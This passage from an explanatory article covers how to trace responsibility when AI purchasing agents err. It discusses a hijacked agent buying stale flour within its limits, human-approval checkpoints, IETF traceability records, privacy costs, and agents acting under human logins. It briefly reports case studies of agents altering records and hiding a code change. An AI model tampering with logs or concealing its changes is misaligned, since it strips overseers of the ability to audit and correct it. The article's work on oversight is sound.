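Loosemore's diagram of the checks includes the rule "No signature, no entry". That works on a channel built for agents, but an undeclared agent uses the customer channel, which doesn't require a signature. He acknowledges elsewhere that a service may be unable to tell such an agent from the customer, and advises treating a valid login as evidence that somebody controls the account, not that a human made the request. His claim that a well-behaved agent will stay within its permission and a hijacked one won't is less convincing, because the agent that bought stale flour for 400 euros was hijacked and still stayed within its permission.

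Some companies already combine limits on agents with human approval. PPC Land's *AI agents now buy media* describes agents that have bought advertising for a supermarket through PubMatic's platform since June 2026. That August, PubMatic published a framework with fixed boundaries, lists of approved advertising space, and points where an agent must wait for a person's approval. The platform also keeps a time-stamped record of the agents' changes, and the supermarket's agency uses it to spot agents departing from their instructions.

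### Records for tracing responsibility

After a bad order, Dana, Orderly and the mill may each have a log, but each log shows only part of what happened. The mill's log contains the signed order, and Orderly's may contain the web page that influenced it. Somebody has to match the entries and compare them with what Dana allowed at the time. This can be slow. Nobody connected the intrusion at Hugging Face to OpenAI's test until two separate investigations were brought together.

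The IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, the proposal behind the November session in San Francisco, aims to define common formats for such records. The records would show the authority under which an action took place and how the permissions changed along the way. Requests between systems would carry information for matching the records. A related IETF draft on the architecture lists financial transactions by agents as its first use case.

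If the flour order had such records, an investigator could see that Orderly's agent delegated the order to a subagent at ten, that the subagent's limit was 390 euros, and that Dana cancelled at 10:05. That would help to decide whether Dana, Orderly or the mill should bear the loss, but it wouldn't prevent the loss or settle what each owes under the law or their contracts.

The record is useful only if the agent can't change it. Anthropic's 2026 case studies include agents that altered records and hid a code change. Orderly should keep the log where the agent can't write to it freely, and the mill should keep its own copy of whatever the agent signed. In the Drift case, the thief deleted some traces of the exports but left the logs intact, so customers could still work out what had been stolen.

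Detailed records also create a new store of private information. To detect prompt injection, the log may have to contain everything the agent read, which for Dana could include her bank balance and her emails to the café next door. The IETF's agenda for the session paired privacy with scope and separated logging from auditing. It allotted speakers 15 minutes to present use cases, from individual users to companies' cloud systems, and set aside half an hour to discuss what a working group should cover. The organisers excluded presentations of solutions, so the meeting was about defining the problem.

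Common formats won't help much when an agent uses a person's own login. The OpenID Foundation reports that some insurers' agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters, and that some private-equity firms' assistants read confidential deal documents with a partner's credentials. All these actions are logged under the human's name. If Dana's agent shops through her browser, the mill's record will show only that Dana bought rye.
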